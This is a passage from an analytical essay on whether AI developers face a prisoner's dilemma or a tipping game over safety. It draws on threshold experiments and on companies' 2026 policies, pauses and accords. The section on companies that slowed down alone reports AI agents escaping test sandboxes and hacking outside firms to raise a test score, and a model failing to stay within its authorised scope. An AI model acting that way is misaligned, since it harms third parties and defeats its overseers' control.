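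People do respond to the size of the risk in this kind of game. In *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* (2021), Szekely, Lipari and colleagues had 286 people play one round a day for 28 days, in groups of six that changed daily. Each person received 100 points a day, and the group had to contribute 300. The risks were 60% and 90%, the same as in two of the AI race groups. Groups reached the target 48% of the time at the lower risk and 75% at the higher. The payoffs may explain the difference. If the other five players each contribute 50 points, the sixth can also contribute 50 and be certain of keeping 50. Contributing nothing would leave the sixth player with an expected 40 points at the lower risk and 10 at the higher.

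Players' earlier experience also mattered. At 90% risk, 82% of groups reached the target if the players had started at that risk, compared with 67% if they had first spent two weeks at 60% risk.

Shared risk may not explain the whole contrast between Szekely and colleagues' experiment and the AI race. Their players also saw the outcome every day and had no prize to win by getting ahead. In Han and colleagues' model, spreading the setback among the racers did not change the results.

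A shared danger does not stop free riding, because players need not pay equal shares. In Milinski and Innocenti's experiment, 190 of the 540 students paid less than £20 in total, and the others often made up the difference. This resembles the mixture of adopters and free riders in LaCroix and Mohseni's quorum model. When four or five members of a group of six paid less than £20, the rest could seldom cover the gap. One group with four such members succeeded only because the other two paid £40 and £28. The Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (2026) reports that around 40% of players in this and other studies were free riders of this kind, and that the researchers think binding rules are needed.

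In 60 of the 90 groups, Milinski and Innocenti checked the fund every second round up to the eighth and took money from everybody if it was behind schedule. Payments rose before these checks and fell afterwards, and these groups reached the final target no more often than those that faced no early losses. This counts against the hope that a few damaging AI incidents would be enough to make developers cooperate.

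Players in these games know exactly how much they must contribute. According to *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, fear of crossing a known threshold gives the game two equilibria and makes cooperation almost assured, even if the damage from crossing it is uncertain. Uncertainty about where the threshold lies turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation collapses. AI developers don't know how much capability or how little safety work would bring disaster, so this finding supports the more pessimistic version of the diagram.

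### How large a minority it takes

When there are two equilibria, a committed minority may be able to move everyone else from one to the other. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested this with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing it if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the experimenters added confederates who always used a different name.

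In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, the old name survived, and an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new one at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, most of the others switched. In one pair of trials, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

If both names pay the same, the payoff curves cross where half the players use each name. A quarter using the new name can be enough to tip the group because players go by recent experience, which Centola and colleagues estimated at about the last twelve encounters. By chance, some players meet the new name unusually often and switch, so others then meet it more often. In their model, the critical share is lower for people with shorter memories, and they stress that 25% is not universal.

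Later work confirms that the share varies. *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* reports simulations of 1,000 people in which a new behaviour never spread when the committed minority was below 19% and spread quickly when it was above 25%. Between those levels, how long it took to spread depended on how many people were "explorers".

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) varied the tipping point. Their 1,020 participants, mostly in groups of 20, chose between blue and green. At first everybody earned more from blue, but their preferences changed one by one until everybody earned more from green. Players who failed to match their partner paid a penalty, which was larger the more people chose the other colour. If b is the gain from choosing the preferred colour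 and p is the maximum penalty, the tipping point is 0.5 − 0.5(b/p). When b is 40% of p, for example, the tipping point is 30%.

| Condition | Tipping point | Groups that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Higher gain | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Baseline with an opinion poll | 43% | 5 of 6 |

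The last row matters most for a group stuck at a bad equilibrium. The poll left the payoffs unchanged and only let people state which colour they preferred, yet nearly every group switched. When people instead got faster news of what others were doing, only one group in six switched, perhaps because those trying to lead the switch quickly saw that they were alone. Even in groups that switched, most people who went first would have earned more if everybody had stayed with blue.

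### From volunteers to companies

None of these experiments can show which diagram AI developers face, because the experimenters chose the payoffs. Centola and colleagues, for example, paid players for matching, which built in two equilibria. Nobody in their game could gain by being the only one to use the old name, whereas an AI developer might gain a great deal by being the only one to race.

Companies also face much higher stakes than the volunteers in Fernández Domingos and Han's race, who competed for a prize worth £2. A company with billions at stake can study its options for months, so the apparent noise in the volunteers' choices is a poor guide to its behaviour. But the volunteers knew their exact risk, while a company has to guess. They were also anonymous and could not talk to each other, whereas companies can negotiate and make public promises. Talking may help. In *Communicating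 sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, communication helped cooperative players to persevere when their group fell behind, though it did not change the behaviour of committed free riders.

The importance of expectations is more likely to apply to AI companies. Andreoni and colleagues' poll worked because people already wanted to switch and were waiting for one another, and companies could be in that position too. The percentages are less useful because Centola and colleagues' confederates kept using the new name whatever the others did, whereas a company that adopts a costly safety practice early has to keep paying for it while it waits for rivals to follow.

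## What AI companies have said and done

No AI company publishes its payoffs, so outsiders have to infer them from its promises and actions. Promises that depend on rivals are especially useful because they can suggest a company's threshold, which is how many others must adopt a practice before it will. The companies don't draw Schelling's diagram, so placing their policies and actions on it is an interpretation.

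### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out the safeguards needed at each level of dangerous capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This commitment had a threshold of zero because it applied whatever other companies did.

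Anthropic abandoned this approach in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.4, from July 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. For AI that could automate the work of top research teams, for example, Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work, search the logs for signs of trouble and publish risk reports that outsiders review. Its recommendation for the industry is more demanding, and says each developer should make a convincing case that using or stealing its models would not make even a team backed by a leading state much more likely to cause a catastrophe.

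An appendix lists three commitments that depend on competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or that coincide with a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
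| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument | To match or exceed their reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

On the diagnostic question, Anthropic has promised to match careful competitors, so it would adopt if everybody else did. This is a two-equilibrium case with the tipping point at the far right, because a single careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the promise. If every developer followed the same rule, universal adoption would last once they reached it, but no developer would adopt first. Anthropic makes no promise in the appendix for a close race against one careless rival, although it says that it would "strongly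 consider" pausing in other situations too.

A company's promise is weaker evidence of what it will do than its payoffs are, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma could make the same promise while expecting that its competitors would never all meet the condition. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation in the table applies, and its board can change the policy.

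Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, it argues, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. On this argument, the first developer to pause would not only lose out itself but could also leave everybody worse off. In Schelling's basic diagram, by contrast, each additional adopter makes the others better off.

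Critics reject both Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause and its reasoning. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and The Next Web reported that the organisers cited this decision. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race to superintelligence induces others to race. If so, Anthropic helps create the competitive pressure it cites as its reason for not committing alone.

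Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes the company can also influence its rivals to adopt safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This would make adoption the better choice at both ends of the diagram, since a company would gain recruits by being the first to adopt and lose them by being the last. But it works only when the recruits are worth more to a company than what it gives up to adopt the practice, and Amodei concedes that the effect is strongest for a company in the lead, where its presence also speeds up the field.

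In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework under which it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to AiNews, OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, avoid a meaningful increase in the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the industry. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* said that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

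Under both OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's appendix, one careless rival can affect what a company does, but the two rules start from opposite ends of the diagram. A company following OpenAI's clause adopts and may relax after a rival defects, while a company following Anthropic's promise to match competitors waits until all of them have adopted. A group of companies with OpenAI's rule could therefore begin at "all adopt" and stay there, but a group with Anthropic's rule would need another way to get there. OpenAI later issued a new framework covering a model's whole life cycle on 18 November 2026, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026).

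### Calls to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", with 1,134 signatures at first and more than 1,300 later. They urged the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down on its own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording and that pacing was "in everyone's interest".

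Axios called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma in its headline, but the signatories' remarks don't establish that. They said that no company can slow down alone and that slowing down is in everyone's interest, and both would also be true in a case with two equilibria. They didn't say whether a company would speed up again if all its rivals had slowed down, which would distinguish the two cases. The OpenAI researcher Leo Gao warned that "we must coordinate to slow down the race," which also leaves that question open.

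The same is true of most later statements by company heads. In September, Amodei proposed that companies admit evaluators with the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States try to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. That month, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*), and he called for global standards. OpenAI has also said that it will slow development when necessary but that companies need shared standards for when to slow or stop. A company would want such standards in either case.

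A few remarks go further and, taken literally, are promises to hold back whatever rivals do. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They wrote that they would rather never build it than surrender humanity's control over its own future. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But each company would judge the danger for itself, and none of the three men says how much risk would make it hold back.

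OpenAI argues that shared rules are needed so that cautious companies don't fall behind. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Those details determine whether a proposal could work in a prisoner's dilemma.

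The most common objection to all these proposals is that China would not slow down. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear a slowdown would hand China the lead, and that Chinese models that anyone can download are closing the gap. The damage from a permanent holdout would depend on the payoffs. In the earlier example with eleven developers, ten adopters get 12 each even if the eleventh never joins, and one that quit would get 9, so the agreement survives. In the six-developer example, the five adopters would need a binding agreement. If only one developer can win, a single holdout is enough to make the others race.

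Amodei himself uses the China argument against a complete halt, saying that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he thinks that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that there are other ways to hold China back. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with him about much else, accepts this. The view fits Fudenberg and Koh's result that a rival can race harmlessly while it is catching up. However, a slowdown shrinks the lead, which weakens the argument.

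### Companies that slowed down alone

Events in the second half of 2026 contradict the claim that no AI developer can move first. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

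In August, OpenAI announced a broader slowdown. It paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, TechSpot reported. It also suspended research in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet, and resumed only some of it, under tighter controls. New monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, according to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*.

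OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, and said it did so "at a real competitive cost". Later that month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship model planned for October. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said the model had not met the company's standards for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users clearly what it had done (梁, 2026, *你放假，AI在进化*).

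Anthropic did not follow at first. Four days before the August announcement, it had published a 186-page report in which it argued that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards it described. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the two companies were publicly diverging and that neither was stopping. On 22 September, both companies released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) presented the releases as a price war.

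On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model follows its users' intentions and human values). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that he called the decision proactive and not a response to an incident. The announcement came more than three months after OpenAI's August pause, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI's restraint caused Anthropic's. However, InfoQ points out that Anthropic credited OpenAI, in a footnote, with having assessed the risks of internal training and deployment since the summer. OpenAI responded to Anthropic's delay within hours with its proposal for shared limits, rather than a matching delay.

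These pauses are hard to explain if adopting alone always lowers a company's payoff, but a short pause may benefit the company. Andrew Freedman of the safety non-profit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left OpenAI without one. Some bank analysts thought that shelving Astra made commercial sense, since an accident could bring lawsuits, penalties and a loss of trust. OpenAI also had another model to sell, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it released at the same time and which nearly matched Astra on coding and computer use at a fifth of the price. A newer flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November.

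Investors didn't punish Anthropic either. Its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that six weeks of restraint is ruinous, though a single day's price is a poor measure of what a delay costs, particularly as rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption were circulating that weekend.

Another explanation is that the companies weren't giving anything up. Some commenters quoted by 刘 suspected that a safety pause could be cover for a training run that had gone badly, and outsiders can't easily tell the difference. But OpenAI had a plausible reason to pause under its own rules. Its *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development for any model at the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk, whether or not the company planned to release it, and OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached that level.

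Amodei wants a law under which a significantly more capable model could not help to develop its successors for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic itself is testing a 14-day wait. It may think this is the longest it can wait while rivals have no such rule, although Amodei also argues that even 14 days would prevent the tightest loop, in which a new model starts improving its successor immediately. "Adopt" therefore needs a definite meaning, because a company may find a two-week wait worthwhile whatever others do and still refuse a three-month wait unless a law binds everyone.

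### Why a rising count of safety frameworks doesn't prove tipping

Developers give up much less by publishing a safety framework than by slowing down, and the practice has spread quickly. Anthropic published the first one, and OpenAI published its own on 18 December 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had such policies by March 2025.

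| By | Companies with a published framework | Newly added |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 2 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| End of 2024 | 5 | Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver |
| March 2025 | 12 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI |

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Most of the seven companies that first published in 2025 did so within weeks of that deadline. A company waiting for rivals would have no particular reason to publish around the date of a summit. The timing therefore suggests that the deadline influenced these companies, even though the count looks like a cascade in which each company joins because others have.

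Legal requirements then began to replace companies' promises. The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, with a chapter on safety frameworks for the most capable models. California passed SB 53 in September, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December. A framework published since then may show only that a company is obeying the law. OpenAI (2026) said as much about its additional *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which explains how the company's practices align with SB 53 and the European code.

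The number of adopters alone can't show whether developers are responding to one another, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose the number of adopters among eleven developers rises over five years from 1 to 2, 5, 8 and then 11. That would happen if one developer had a threshold of 0, one of 1, three of 2, three of 5 and three of 8. It would also happen if the developers ignored one another and a regulator raised the penalty for not adopting each year, so that it exceeded more developers' costs of adopting. The two groups would behave differently only if the regulator later dropped the penalty. All eleven developers in the group with thresholds would continue, because each would see ten others adopting, while in the other group only those that had never needed a penalty would continue.

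A shared shock can produce the same pattern. Every major AI company reported cyber incidents in the summer of 2026, so if several tightened their safeguards afterwards, they may have been reacting to the same danger rather than to each other. In 1993 the economist Charles Manski used the term "reflection problem" for the difficulty of separating a group's influence on its members from other causes of their similar behaviour. The seasons when the hockey league made helmets optional offered a partial solution, but no government has yet withdrawn a requirement to publish frameworks to see which companies would keep publishing them.

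GovAI writes that the early frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for the European rules. Two early adopters may therefore have brought in the other developers by giving legislators something to copy, without directly changing any rival's payoff.

A company can also publish a policy without fully complying with it. When Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under its policy, it found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, left some basic techniques out of its tests, and not designed some evaluations to show the safety margin that the policy required. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Even larger changes to a policy don't affect the count of adopters. Anthropic still counted as one adopter after it replaced its unconditional promise to pause, and so did OpenAI after it stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation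 as a critical risk, a change that Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*.

### How far the White House accord resembles a league rule

On 29 September 2026, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

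Like the National Hockey League's helmet rule, the accord sets a common date for competitors to act, so none has to go first and hope the rest will follow. Auditors could also make it harder to hide new capabilities, as Fudenberg and Koh hope outside evaluators will. But the companies' commitments are voluntary, whereas the league could keep a player who broke the rule off the ice. The accord also doesn't bind Chinese developers, and hiring an auditor doesn't oblige a company to slow down.

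Companies may be under more pressure to follow the accord than the word "voluntary" suggests. In June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and an analysis published by Lawfare in October described the government's nominally voluntary review of new models as a licensing system in practice. If a company expects similar treatment for ignoring the accord, that prospect is something like a fine of unknown size.

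If all six companies have auditors by the deadline, that won't show which version of the diagram applies, because some might have hired them anyway. Anthropic committed on its own to admitting embedded evaluators before the accord recommended similar steps to the industry, much as most hockey players wore helmets before the league required them. It would be more informative to see whether the companies kept paying their auditors if the government lost interest in the accord.
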